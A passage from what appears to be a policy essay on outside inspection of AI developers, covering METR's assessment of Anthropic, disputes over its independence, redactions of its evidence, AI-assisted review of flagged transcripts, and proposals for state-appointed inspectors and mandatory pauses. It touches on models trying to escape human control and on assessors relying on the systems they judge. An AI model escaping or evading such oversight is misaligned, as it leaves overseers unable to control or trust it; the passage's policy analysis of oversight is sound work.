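Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank can't send its examiners away. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them.

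METR's published criticism suggests these ties haven't silenced it. The other two objections are stronger. Anthropic's large search for incidents flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer inspection. Six people who each read one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 13 years to finish, so Anthropic had Claude read them instead. Outside assessors would also have to use AI for most of this work, and if they used the company's own models, they would be relying partly on the systems they were judging.

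Redactions limit what outsiders can learn. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable aim, and METR could at least disclose what kind of evidence was missing. But readers have to trust METR's judgment, much as they would have to trust a government agency that kept its tests secret.

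The more basic problem, according to Cotra, is that companies don't make standardized safety claims that an auditor could verify, and nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. More access helps an assessor learn what a company knows, but companies lack these methods too.

### Private research under public inspection

A government could keep the useful parts of these arrangements and require them by law. The largest developers could be required to admit inspectors chosen and paid by the state. Cleared officials could read the full evidence even when the public version was redacted, because the government is not a rival developer. Inspectors could move between companies every few years so they did not become too close to any of them.

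The Navy's certification of privately built submarines shows that this division of work can succeed, but the Navy can insist on its terms because it is the only buyer. Inspectors of AI companies would instead need legal power to stop a training run or a release. Thierer prefers generally applicable regulation to public ownership, so some opponents of a national project might accept such a law if Congress wrote it narrowly.

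Public ownership could make inspection worse. If the government owned half of an AI company, as Sanders proposes, it would earn money whenever the company released a successful product. The agency deciding whether the product was safe would then work for one of the company's owners. A government that wants to inspect AI companies should avoid buying shares in them, or at least keep the inspectors independent of the officials who manage those shares.

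Inspection also has to start early. A model can cause harm during training or while a company uses it internally, months before the public sees it. The 30 days of access that the US government now asks for before some releases would come too late to prevent this harm. Assessors who work inside a company can see problems sooner, which is the best reason to build on the present arrangement instead of replacing it.

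A law could also provide much of the benefit claimed for a single project. If every American developer had to pause at the same threshold, none would lose ground to a domestic rival by being careful. In the earlier example, the leading company could then wait up to nine months instead of two, without any merger. Foreign developers could still continue, as they could under a national project.

Inspection doesn't pay for research that companies have no reason to do, so the government would have to fund that separately, for instance by training Hammond's easier-to-understand models and giving outside researchers access to them. This would cost far less than taking over the companies, and a disappointing result would not delay anyone's product.
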